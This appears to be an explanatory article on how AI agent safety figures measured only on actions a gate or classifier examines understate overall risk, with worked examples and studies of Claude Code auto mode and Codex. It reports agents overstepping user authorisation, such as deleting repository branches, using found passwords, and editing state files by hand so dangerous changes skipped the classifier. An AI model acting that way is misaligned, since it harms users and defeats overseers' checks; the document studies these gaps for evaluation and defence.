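# Conditional safety claims: violation rates measured only on the situations a defence covers

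## What a violation rate on covered situations measures

A conditional safety claim gives the rate at which an AI system breaks its rules in a limited set of situations, usually those that one safeguard covers. Such claims are mostly made about AI agents, programs in which a language model does a job for someone by calling software tools, such as tools for looking up a record, sending an email or paying out money. Because an agent's mistakes have real effects, developers often put an automatic check between the model and its tools, then count the forbidden actions that still get through. This count is often close to zero, but even a correct count can leave out most of the harm, because the agent also acts in situations the check does not cover.

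### A refund agent and its gate

Consider a shop where an agent handles complaints. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a model, some tools and a set of instructions. Here these are a language model, functions that read orders and pay out money, and the shop's written refund policy. When a customer writes in, the model repeatedly calls a tool and reads the result until an exit condition is met, such as a closing message to the customer. One complete episode is a run. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, write a run as a chain of states and actions, s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ, where each arrow is an action that takes the agent from one state to the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a test with fixed inputs a task and each attempt at it a trial, which is the same as a run here.

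Suppose the policy allows refunds of up to $100 without a staff member's approval, and only to the card that paid. An agent that sends $400 to a gift card has committed a violation, which is an action that breaks a stated rule. (Some evaluators count the whole run as the violation, which changes how the rate is calculated.) The payment software may well process the refund without reporting an error. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested a small model as an airline's service agent on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. In 78% of the failures they observed, the agent left the airline's database in a wrong state and no tool reported an error.

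Their remedy is a gate, a defence that examines a proposed action before it runs and allows or blocks it. Formally, it is a function that takes the tool's name, the call's arguments and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". It doesn't call a language model or change any data. If it rejects the call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

### Two rates from the same 10,000 actions

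The shop built its gate for the order system. The gate checks that the agent opens only the customer's own orders, and that refunds stay within the $100 limit and go to the right card. Later the shop added a loyalty system, which lets the agent grant store credit. The gate has no rules for store credit, so it lets those calls through unchecked.

An evaluator now records 1,000 runs of ten actions each. To keep the numbers simple, every run consists of eight look-ups, one card refund and one grant of store credit. An action is a covered situation if the shop designed the gate for it and the gate examines it.

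| | Actions | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered (order system) | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
| Uncovered (store credit) | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| All | 10,000 | 109 | 1.09% |

Coverage, c, is the share of situations that the gate covers, here 90% of actions. The violation rate is 0.1% on covered actions (the covered rate, r_c) and 10% on the rest (the uncovered rate, r_u). The end-to-end rate, R, is the violation rate over all actions in the evaluation. It equals the average of r_c and r_u weighted by coverage, which is 1.09% here.

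Every count in this table is correct, but the end-to-end rate is almost eleven times the covered rate. A shop that published only the first row would leave out 100 of the 109 violations.

The 1.09% figure comes from an evaluation and does not measure deployed risk, which is the probability of violations in real use, weighted by harm where someone has stated the weights. Deployed risk depends on how often real customers ask for store credit and how much money is misdirected each time.

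### What goes into the denominator

Of the 10,000 actions, 8,000 are look-ups, and none of these broke a rule, so an evaluator could reasonably leave them out. The covered rate is then 9 in 1,000 refunds, or 0.9%, and the end-to-end rate is 109 in 2,000 actions, or 5.45%, although the agent's behaviour is the same. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) count only calls that change data when measuring their own gate, on the ground that look-ups would dilute the rate.

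The violation rate is higher still when counted by run. Between 100 and 109 of the 1,000 runs contain a violation, depending on how many of the nine bad refunds fall in the same runs as bad credits, so the rate per run is at least 10%. Counting by task can raise it again. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials succeeds in all of three trials only about 42% of the time. By the same reasoning, if an evaluator runs each task three times and marks it as failed when any run contains a violation, a rate of 10% per run becomes about 27% per task, assuming that the runs are independent and the tasks equally hard.

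A gate can also change the denominator by blocking calls. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, Yu and colleagues compared 250 runs without their gate to 250 runs with it. Without the gate, 234 of 353 data-changing calls (66.3%) were violations; with it, 3 of 116 (2.6%) were. Violations fell 26-fold per call but 78-fold per run, because the gated agent also made only a third as many data-changing calls. The 116 calls exclude 226 attempts that the gate refused. If those are included, the three violations make up 0.9% of 342 attempts. Yu and colleagues publish the counts, so readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

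Coverage also needs a unit. The shop's gate covers 90% of actions, but it covers no run completely, because every run includes a store credit, which the gate doesn't check. If the policy has three rules that the gate checks and one on store credit, the gate covers 75% of the rules.

The denominator of the false-negative rate includes only dangerous actions. Suppose that the agent proposed 60 forbidden card refunds, and the gate stopped 51 and let nine through. The gate's false-negative rate is 9 in 60, or 15%. The covered rate is only 0.1%, mostly because 8,940 of the 9,000 covered actions were harmless to begin with. Without the gate, the rate on these actions would have been 60 in 9,000, or about 0.7%. If the 100 bad store credits also count as dangerous actions, the defence let through 109 out of 160, or 68%.

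Wang and colleagues report figures of this second kind. They had a language model write safety rules for a household robot. The rules had a precision of 95.56% (the share of flagged cases that were hazardous) and a recall of 70.96% (the share of hazardous cases that were flagged), so the false-negative rate was about 29%. Their test of a code-writing agent used 25 categories of risk with 30 risky instructions in each. A test set like this is useful for finding what a check misses, but it doesn't measure how often a working agent meets such instructions, which is needed to convert a false-negative rate into a rate per action.

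### Three things called coverage

So far, "coverage" has meant what the defence examines. Writers on agent safety also use the word for at least two other things, and coverage can be high in one sense and low in the others.

Apparent coverage depends partly on what the evaluation tests. If the evaluator's script never has a customer ask for store credit, the report will show 9 violations in 9,000 actions and an apparent coverage of 100%, and readers won't be able to tell that anything is missing. A better gate wouldn't help, because the gap is in the test. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a gate on seven of the 14 domains of DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and discloses that number.

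The other is what the gate's rules express. Suppose the shop's policy also forbids refunds for items that the customer damaged, but no rule in the gate mentions damage. A customer who lies about the damage can then get an $80 refund, even though the gate examines every refund and the evaluation may include such customers. Sankar and colleagues translated into formal rules only the parts of τ²-bench's written policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. With their gate in place, the agents executed no call that the formal rules forbid, but a language model that judged the same runs against the full written policy still flagged 6.5% of them in the version where the gate explains its refusals. An audit found requirements in the written policy that the formal rules lack, but it also found that the judge had sometimes ignored evidence available to the gate, so the 6.5% is only a rough measure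 of what the rules leave out.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also uses *coverage*, but in a narrower sense. It defines "world-model coverage", which concerns the facts available to a check, and derives from it an upper limit on the share of violations the check can detect. For example, a good rule about damaged goods is useless if the shop's database does not record damage.

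### Fail-open and fail-closed

The gate's default determines what happens to an uncovered action. The shop's gate is fail-open, so it lets store credit through because it has no rule for it. A fail-closed gate refuses any action it cannot positively approve. If the shop had chosen that default, the gate would have refused all 1,000 store credits, including the 100 violations, and the end-to-end rate would have been 9 in 10,000 proposed actions, or 0.09%. The shop would also have turned away 900 customers who were owed their credit.

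Reddy and colleagues designed their gates to fail open. If a gate crashes, the call goes ahead, so that a programming error in the gate does not block legitimate work. Sankar and colleagues' gate instead denies any action that no rule permits, and any action for which the data a rule needs are missing or malformed. On DTap, they ran it with no permissions to change anything. Attacks that directly gave the agent a malicious instruction succeeded in 5.9% of cases, down from 57.9%, but the agents' success at ordinary, harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom domain, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, success at these tasks stayed at 75%. So the harm that refusing by default does to ordinary work seems to depend mostly on how much of that work lies outside the permissions.

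A single gate can fail closed on one rule and fail open on another. Yu and colleagues distinguish preconditions, which block a call until some condition holds, from prohibitions, which block it while some condition holds. When the relevant fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call and a prohibition silently allows it. In the shop, "refund over $100 only once a manager's approval is on file" fails closed, while "no refund if the account is under investigation for fraud" fails open whenever the fraud department has not filled in its field. A failure in the check itself can also let a call through. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) describes an optional policy check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, in which five of six return paths allow the call. No default affects an action that never passes through the gate.

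### What conditional rates are good for

Computing rates on a subset is still useful. The split into 0.1% and 10% lets an engineer see that store credit is the place to look, which the 1.09% alone would not.

Reddy and colleagues used such a split to test whether their gates had caused an improvement in task success. Over all 50 airline tasks, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. It rose by 19.2 percentage points on the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something at least once, and by 5.0 points on the other 24, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The gain is concentrated where the gates acted, as one would expect if the gates caused it. They also compared each gate's blocked calls with the benchmark's reference solution. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but only two of the baggage gate's 42 were, so the baggage gate was nearly worthless, which the overall success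 rate could not have revealed.

Some guarantees are also true only when stated conditionally. Sankar and colleagues prove that their gate allows a call only if the call satisfies the formal policy. It follows that the agent cannot bring about a change that the policy forbids, provided that every consequential call passes through the gate and the gate's data match the real state of the system. Engineers have a general format for such claims, the assume-guarantee contract, which Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose for agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. Under such a contract, if an assumption A holds, the component delivers a property Γ with at least a stated probability. For the shop, A is "the action goes through the order system", Γ is "the action complies with the policy", and the probability, on the evaluator's figures,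 is about 99.9%. This format lets separate teams certify separate components, each against its own assumption. Bensalem and colleagues also make clear that guarantees resting on a certified domain lapse once the agent operates outside it.

The contract therefore implies nothing about store credit. The violation rate there happens to be 10%, but the contract would be just as true if it were zero or 60%. A manager who hears "0.1%" and takes it for the chance that the agent's next action breaks the policy is confusing the probability of a violation given coverage with the probability of a violation. The choice of headline figure can invite the same mistake. Reddy and colleagues measured a gain of 30.0 percentage points in task success on eight airline tasks picked because they were rich in the failures that the gates address. The same run gave a gain of 12.4 points over all 50 tasks. They made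 12.4 the headline figure and call 30.0 an upper bound.

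## How covered and uncovered situations combine into deployed risk

The refund agent's end-to-end rate was an average of two rates, each weighted by how often its kind of action occurs. The same holds for any defence with coverage c, covered rate r_c and uncovered rate r_u:

R = c·r_c + (1 − c)·r_u.

Every violation happens in either a covered or an uncovered situation, so the overall violation rate is the sum of two probabilities. The probability that the gate covers a situation and a violation occurs is c × r_c, and the probability that the gate doesn't cover the situation and a violation occurs is (1 − c) × r_u. For the refund agent, the sum is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.09%. The formula holds however the gate works, and the violations need not be independent. Coverage and violation rates must use the same unit, so a reader can't combine a coverage of 75% of rules with a violation rate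 per action.

To estimate deployed risk, the shop needs the values from real use. If store credits make up a fifth of the agent's actions instead of a tenth, c is 80% and R is 2.08%, even though neither violation rate has changed.

In *SafeRestore*, Yang and Wang (2026) set up this kind of calculation for industrial inspection. Their software sharpens or smooths an image before a detector looks for defects, and it sends doubtful images to human review. They count false alarms separately for images with and without defects, so that a factory can weight the two rates by its own share of defective parts. Reweighting helps only while the rates themselves stay the same. In the one training repetition out of five that met their limits, the detector missed most of the defect in 11.3% of the defective test images that the software returned. On 67 images of defect types that they had held back from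 training and tuning, such losses rose to between 81.1% and 90.3%, which reweighting the earlier figures would not have predicted.

### When nobody has measured the uncovered rate

Suppose the shop publishes only that the gate covers 90% of actions and that 0.1% of those covered actions are violations. The uncovered rate could then be anything from 0 to 100%, so R lies between c·r_c and c·r_c + (1 − c), which is 0.09% to 10.09%. The interval is ten percentage points wide because the gate leaves out 10% of actions. R is at the bottom of the interval if the agent never grants a wrong credit, and at the top if it gets every credit wrong. The published figures would be the same in both cases, so no analysis of them can distinguish between the two.

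Econometricians call this situation partial identification. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines it as the case where the observed data are compatible with several values of a quantity. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains that such problems persist however large the sample grows. Testing another million card refunds would give the shop a very precise estimate of r_c but leave the ten points unchanged. Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) derives the corresponding interval for missing data in general and shows that it is the narrowest possible without further assumptions, because any other valid interval contains it.

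The usual complaint about such intervals is that they are too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, the statistician William Cochran tried them on surveys with missing answers in 1953 and gave them up for that reason. A range of "between 0.09% and 10.09%" wouldn't help a manager much in deciding whether to launch the agent, either. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the uncovered actions, and some assumptions are much better than others.

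Anyone who reads 0.1% as the rate for the whole agent assumes that r_u equals r_c. This is hard to defend, since the gate is designed to lower r_c and has no effect on r_u. A more reasonable assumption is that store credits go wrong as often as card refunds and look-ups would without the gate, which is 60 times in 9,000 actions. R would then be 0.16%, only a seventh of the true figure. Manski calls relying on untenable assumptions of this kind "wishful extrapolation".

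Partial knowledge of r_u is more useful. If an audit of the shop's ledger showed that at most one credit in five is wrong, the upper end would drop to 2.09%. The shop can also solve the formula for r_u to find how high it can be before the agent misses a target. To keep R below 1%, r_u must stay below (1% − 0.09%) / 0.1, or 9.1%. People who know the loyalty system may well have an opinion on whether fewer than one credit in eleven is wrong, even if nobody has counted.

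### What a better gate could still gain

Nine of the agent's 109 violations occur in situations the gate examines. If the shop's engineers made the gate perfect in those situations, the covered rate would fall from 0.1% to zero, and total violations would fall from 109 to 100. Improving the gate's performance in the situations it already examines can therefore reduce total violations by at most c·r_c / R, here about 8%.

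The engineers would do far better by extending the gate to store credit, even with mediocre rules. The current gate misses 15% of forbidden card refunds. If the new rules also missed 15% of forbidden credits, 15 of the 100 would be issued, and the total getting through would fall to 24.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* tests how missing facts similarly limit what a checker can catch. It deletes records at random from the data its checker consults, with 50 trials at each level of deletion. The checker caught a steadily smaller share of violations as more records were deleted, but it never raised a false alarm, so an operator who looked only at whether its alarms were correct would not have noticed the decline.

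These calculations hold r_u fixed, which may be optimistic. If the gate rejects a $400 refund and the agent grants a $400 store credit instead, which the gate doesn't check, the violation still occurs and r_u rises.

### Ranking two defences

Suppose a shop has to choose between two gates. Gate A covers 70% of actions and lets through no violations among them. Gate B covers 95% of actions, with a violation rate of 1% among them.

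| | Coverage | Covered rate | R if r_u is 20% | R if r_u is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate A | 70% | 0% | 6% | 0% to 30% |
| Gate B | 95% | 1% | 1.95% | 0.95% to 5.95% |

If 20% of uncovered actions are violations with either gate, A's end-to-end rate is 0.3 × 20%, or 6%, and B's is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.95%. A therefore leads to about three times as many violations, even though its violation rate on covered actions is 0% and B's is 1%. A would have the lower end-to-end rate only if r_u were below 3.8%.

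This reversal assumes that r_u is the same for both gates, but there is no particular reason to expect that, because the gates skip different situations. The 30% that A skips might be mostly look-ups, of which 2% break a rule, while the 5% that B skips might be bank transfers, of which 60% do. A's rate would then be 0.6% and B's 3.95%. If nobody knows r_u for either gate, the two intervals overlap and the published figures can't be used to rank the gates. A cautious buyer might still take B, whose rate can't exceed 5.95%. It is better to run both gates on the same tasks and count every violation, including those in situations a gate skips.

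### From actions to whole runs

Customers and managers mostly care about whole runs, and even when a gate covers most actions, most runs can include one it doesn't cover. If a run has 20 actions and the gate has an independent 90% chance of covering each, about 88% of runs (1 − 0.9²⁰) will include at least one action the gate doesn't examine.

If the actions aren't independent, 90% coverage per action is compatible with anywhere from 0% to 90% of runs being wholly covered. The share is 90% if the uncovered actions fill a tenth of the runs from start to finish, and 0% if they are spread so that every run contains at least one. None of the refund agent's ten-action runs is wholly covered, whereas independence would predict 35%.

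A low violation rate per action can become a much higher rate per run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard model, in which each step fails with the same probability λ if no earlier step has failed. A run of T steps then succeeds with probability (1 − λ)ᵀ. Over 20 actions, a violation rate of 0.1% per action becomes about 2% per run, and 1.09% becomes almost 20%. If we don't assume independence, the share of runs with a violation at 1.09% per action could be as low as 1.09%, if every action in those runs is a violation, or as high as 21.8%, if no run has more than one.

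Real agents seem to fail in clusters. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) chains up to 20 segments, each of which the model also attempts on its own. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single segments, so if segment failures were independent, it would succeed on about 35% of the longest chains, but it succeeded on 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the last segment and the earlier results that later ones depend on, so some early failures don't count. The other likely cause is that a model that succeeds on the early segments in an environment tends to succeed on the later ones too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes, on evidence it rates as moderate, that errors make later errors more likely. It recommends using a failure rate that depends on the run's history.

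When failures cluster, a given rate per action produces fewer bad runs, with more failures in each. But both works study errors in doing the task, and whether uncovered actions cluster depends on what customers ask for. An evaluator who has the logs should count the runs directly.

A defence's score can depend on whether it is calculated over steps or whole interactions. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) re-scores a guard model called TS-Guard on 731 steps from 197 interactions. Harmful interactions average 7.29 steps and benign ones 1.65, so the harmful ones make up 37% of interactions but 72% of steps. TS-Guard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on the harmful class, is 0.902 when every step counts equally and 0.719 when every interaction does. Its balanced accuracy, which gives harmful and benign cases equal weight, is similar either way (0.754 and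 0.776), so most of the drop in F1 comes from the smaller share of harmful cases.

### Weighting by harm

So far a misdirected $5 and a misdirected $20,000 have counted the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity, following Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick's classic formulation of 1981. Applied to both parts of the agent's work, this gives

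expected harm per action = c·r_c·h_c + (1 − c)·r_u·h_u,

where h_c and h_u are the average harm of a covered and an uncovered violation.

Suppose the shop has extended its gate to store credit, so the gate now covers everything except supplier payments, which make up one in a thousand of the agent's actions. Out of 10,000 actions, the gate covers 9,990 and lets through ten violations, which lose $50 each. Of the ten supplier payments, two go to the wrong account and lose $20,000 each. Coverage is 99.9% and the end-to-end violation rate is only 0.12%, yet the shop has lost $40,500, including $40,000 from the two misdirected payments. The average loss is $4.05 per action, of which five cents comes from covered actions.

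The interval's width is the uncovered share times the range of possible outcomes, so it also grows with the harm an uncovered action could do. If a supplier payment can lose at most $20,000, the uncovered 0.1% of actions adds between $0 and $20 to the expected loss per action. If there is no maximum loss, the interval has no upper bound, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives as a limitation of the whole method. A hard limit on payment size can therefore make a bigger difference to what the shop can claim than another decimal place of coverage.

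*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) offers evidence that counting successful attacks and weighing their severity can lead to different conclusions about a defence. It grades each run of an agent under attack by the worst action the agent executed, on a seven-level scale. One defence had an attack success rate of 0%, yet the agent still leaked data across a boundary it should have respected. Another defence lowered the success rate but made the worst outcomes more severe. A panel of language models closely reproduced the reference grades, but it systematically failed to recognise chains of escalating actions.

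Expected harm is an average, and a low average can include a rare disaster among many harmless runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* therefore leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would otherwise score well. A shop that one bad payment could bankrupt needs to know its largest plausible loss as well as its average loss.

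### Models that may decline to answer

Selective classification is an older area of machine learning that measures error rates over a chosen subset of inputs. A model may decline an input it is unsure about. The idea dates to work by C. K. Chow in 1957, and *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) supplies the usual definitions. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g), where f makes a prediction and g accepts or rejects the input. Coverage is the share of inputs that g accepts. Risk is the average loss over the accepted inputs only, so it corresponds to r_c.

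El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that a classifier can achieve zero risk by rejecting every input. They examine how much coverage it can keep if it must never make a mistake, assuming that the data contain no noise and that one of the candidate rules is perfect. If the number of candidate rules is finite, the classifier can accept nearly all inputs once it has seen enough examples. But when there are infinitely many, as for classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line, it has to reject every input under some data distributions.

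Researchers therefore plot risk against coverage. They sort the model's answers by confidence, accept only the most confident ones at first, then lower the threshold step by step and compute the error rate of the accepted answers each time. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv instead let the user set a tolerable risk, and the network declines as many inputs as it must to stay within that risk with high probability.

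Three points on such a curve might look like this for a model that would get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong if it answered them all:

| Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error among answered | Error over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 2% | 1% |
| 800 | 40 | 5% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls the third column selective risk and the last one generalized risk. Selective risk is the probability that an answer is wrong given that the model accepted it. Generalized risk is the probability that the model accepts an answer and that answer is wrong. It equals c·r_c, the lower end of the refund agent's interval.

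For a model that declines, c·r_c is the whole risk of a wrong answer, since a declined question produces none. A fail-open agent acts on what its gate doesn't cover, so its risk also includes (1 − c)·r_u. If the model in the table answered the "declined" questions anyway, there would be 100 wrong answers in every row, and the first row would still show an error rate of 2% among the confident answers. A low selective risk can therefore be an honest selling point for a diagnostic model that leaves declined cases to a doctor, but the same number for a fail-open agent may be a poor guide to its deployed risk.

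When the gate declines a case, somebody else has to handle it, and any mistakes they make still count in the second term of the formula. If the shop's staff reviewed all 1,000 store credits and got 1% of them wrong, they would add ten violations to the gate's nine, and R would be 0.19%.

### Disputes over the summary score

The most common single-number summary of a risk-coverage curve is the area under it, AURC. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calculates it as the average of the error rates among the single most confident answer, the top two, the top three and so on through all the answers. Traub and colleagues object that this gives far too much weight to a few confident mistakes. With 1,000 answers, an error on the most confident one counts almost eleven times as much as an error in the middle of the ranking. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs,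 AURC rated one method above another that was more accurate and better at ranking its own errors. This happened because of a few of the better method's 446 errors, which were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images.

The proposed alternative, the area under the generalized risk curve (AUGRC), is the rate of undetected errors averaged over all thresholds. Under this metric, an error at the top of the ranking counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. On five of six datasets, switching to AUGRC changed which three of 13 confidence scores ranked highest.

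Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, also criticise AUGRC because it gives a declined input no separate value. The score can't distinguish a model that rightly refuses an unanswerable question from one that refuses a question it could have answered. They also prove that AURC can rank one system higher when a measure that accounts for the severity of each error ranks the other higher. In their scheme, a correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points depending on its consequences, and a needless refusal loses 2, since the user has to seek help elsewhere. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is at least (L − 2) / (1 + L). This threshold is 50% when an error loses 5 points and 94% when it loses 50.

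Under this scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than the older GPT-5 (0.730 against 0.735). It answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 61%, but declined 62% of those it should have declined, down from 80%. The penalties used in the scoring are based largely on comparisons by language models, with human checks on a selection. Half of the 15,000 questions are ones a model should decline, so a service whose users seldom ask such questions would have to reweight the results for its own mix.

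Even a well-chosen confidence score can't correct the model's answers. If the model is right on a share p of all cases and answers a share c, its accuracy on the answered cases can't exceed p/c (or 100%, if that is less). In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measure how far real classifiers fall short of this limit and find that the usual recalibration of confidence scores does little to close the gap, because it rescales the scores but rarely changes their order.

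Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, apply the limit to diagnosing rare diseases. Eight small language models ranked the right disease first in about 40% of the less rare cases, but in at most 4.6% of the ultra-rare ones. Even if such a model answered only a tenth of the ultra-rare cases, and those were chosen perfectly, it could be right on no more than 46% of those it answered. An accuracy figure pooled over all patients would hide this. Letting a model decline cases can also hide poor performance on rare ones. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) warns that a clinical model that declines every case from the smaller classes will show high accuracy but poor safety. In that paper's test set, about 70% of cases belong to a single grade, so a model could decline all the others and still have about 70% coverage.

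## Actions that never reach the check

A gate's coverage depends mostly on which kinds of action its designers send to it. Checking every action takes time and money, so most designs let some kinds through unchecked. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a well-documented example. Anthropic has published the rule for which actions get checked and several error rates for the check, and outside researchers have counted the actions that skipped it.

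### How auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code works on a programmer's own computer, where it edits files and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). In its original mode, it asks the user before doing either. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention. Some users switched the requests off. In incidents Anthropic logged internally, one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another tried to run migrations on a production database. Auto mode is a compromise in which a second model, the classifier, gives approvals in the user's place.

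Three kinds of action run without going to the classifier: calls to tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches; anything the user has chosen to always allow; and writes and edits to files inside the project directory. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reviews the same material and reasons step by step. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and withholds the tools' output because hostile instructions usually arrive that way.

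Anthropic gives two reasons for exempting edits inside the project: a classifier call would slow down routine coding, and programmers can review the edits afterwards through version control. Neither reason is that edits are hard to judge, and Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that a file edit shows its changes in the call, whereas a shell command can start a script whose behaviour isn't visible in the command.

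Anthropic was more wary of exemptions that users write. Some users had allowed every command that starts the Python interpreter, which in effect allows any program. Auto mode suspends such rules because otherwise the classifier would never check the commands that could do the most damage. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend is bound to be incomplete.

### Anthropic's error rates

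In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates from three sets of actions:

| Test set | How Anthropic collected it | Error of the first stage alone | Error of both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Employees' own use of Claude Code | 8.5% of harmless calls blocked | 0.4% blocked |
| 52 real overeager actions | Sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
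| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Generated attempts to send out sensitive data, many of them disguised | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

An agent takes an overeager action when it tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it found. The second stage cuts false alarms about twentyfold but increases misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. Asking the agent to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise it to overwrite the branch's history.

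The 17% is the share of dangerous actions that the classifier approved, so it doesn't measure dangerous edits that the classifier never received. Anthropic's sample of 52 actions is small, and it may also leave such edits out. An action entered the sample only if somebody noticed it, and people have fewer chances to notice an edit that runs without a prompt.

The 0.4% has a similar problem, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 10,000 calls were of the kinds that skip the classifier, and including them would lower the rate. Figures for a similar check in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, show how much this can matter. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can act freely, and a model called Auto-review decides whether to approve its requests to act outside it. On internal traffic, OpenAI reports an approval rate of 99.1% for these requests and 99.93% for all actions,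 including those that stayed in the sandbox. If all the refusals came from Auto-review, then 0.9% of the requests is the same number of actions as 0.07% of the total, so Auto-review examined only about 8% of what the agent did. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the feature, lists as a limit that the model evaluates only actions that ask to cross a boundary. The safety of the other 92% depends on how much harm the agent can do inside the sandbox.

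### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) carried out the first independent evaluation of auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests like those an engineer might give an assistant who looks after servers. A quarter asked the agent to delete stale branches of a code repository, and the rest asked it to cancel old jobs on a computing cluster, restart unhealthy services or delete outdated files from cloud storage. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items they could match, and whether a mistake would affect a low-impact or a high-impact system. One version of the cluster task names a single job. Another refers to "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers, which matches several jobs, only some of which belong to the user. A fixed rule based on ticket number, owner and environment determined which items the user had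 authorised. An action counted as dangerous if it touched anything else.

The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in isolated containers with simulated command-line tools. Files in the project directory, such as `jobs.json`, held the state of the simulated systems. Ji and colleagues extracted 253 actions that changed something and had a language model label each one according to the fixed rule. A human independently labelled 50 of them and agreed with the model on 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would move the overall false-negative rate by less than 1.5 points.

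| | Actions | Dangerous | Let through | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examined by the classifier | 160 | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| Edits inside the project, not examined | 93 | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 81.0% is 73.8% to 87.4%. The 100% in the middle row follows from the design, so it would be the same with any classifier. The defence covered 63% of all actions and 64% of the dangerous ones.

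The classifier blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it examined, a false alarm rate of 31.9%. Over all 111 safe actions, the rate was 19.8%, because 42 safe edits skipped the check. Exempting a kind of action can therefore make a system look worse on missed dangers and better on false alarms, even though the classifier is the same.

In many of the edits, the agent couldn't find the command it expected, so it opened the state file and changed the entry by hand. This had the same effect on the imitated system as the command would have. Ji and colleagues found no sign of deliberate evasion; the agent was using the most natural tool it had left.

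Of the 51 dangerous edits that the classifier never examined, 49 were in the cloud-storage tasks and two were in the cluster tasks. We can calculate from the paper's counts that auto mode let through 78 of 84 dangerous actions (92.9%) in the cloud-storage tasks, compared with 29 of the 35 that the classifier examined (82.9%). In the other three kinds of task, it let through 37 of 58 (63.8%), compared with 35 of the 56 examined (62.5%). So exempting edits made almost no difference in those three, where the classifier's mistakes accounted for nearly all the misses.

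Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode, compared with 29.7% using the same model and no permission check. Most of the improvement was in restarting services, where the classifier blocked unauthorised restarts of production systems.

### From 17% to 81%

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these two figures directly. Most of the 64-percentage-point gap between them comes from using different test cases. Among the actions the classifier did examine, Ji and colleagues found a false-negative rate of 70.3%, already 53 points above Anthropic's 17%. Including the unexamined edits adds the other 11 points.

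The split between coverage and harder cases depends on the order of the calculation. If the classifier had missed only 17% of the 91 dangerous actions it examined, the 51 edits would still have gone through, and the end-to-end rate would have been about 47%. Counted this way, coverage explains 30 points and the harder cases 34. Harder cases explain more in either order, but the exemption matters more when the classifier is good. Even a perfect classifier would have let through 51 of the 142 dangerous actions, or 36%.

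The 81.0% comes from a stress test, so it isn't a deployed rate either. Ji and colleagues placed forbidden items next to permitted ones with similar names, and more than half of the actions in their test were dangerous. Dangerous actions are rare enough in ordinary work that Anthropic's set of real ones had only 52. Estimating a deployed rate would require knowing how often real requests are ambiguous in this way and how often the agent responds with an edit, which neither study measured. Ji and colleagues also tested only one model, with one run per request, and Anthropic may have changed the classifier since April 2026.

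### Whether an edit can be undone

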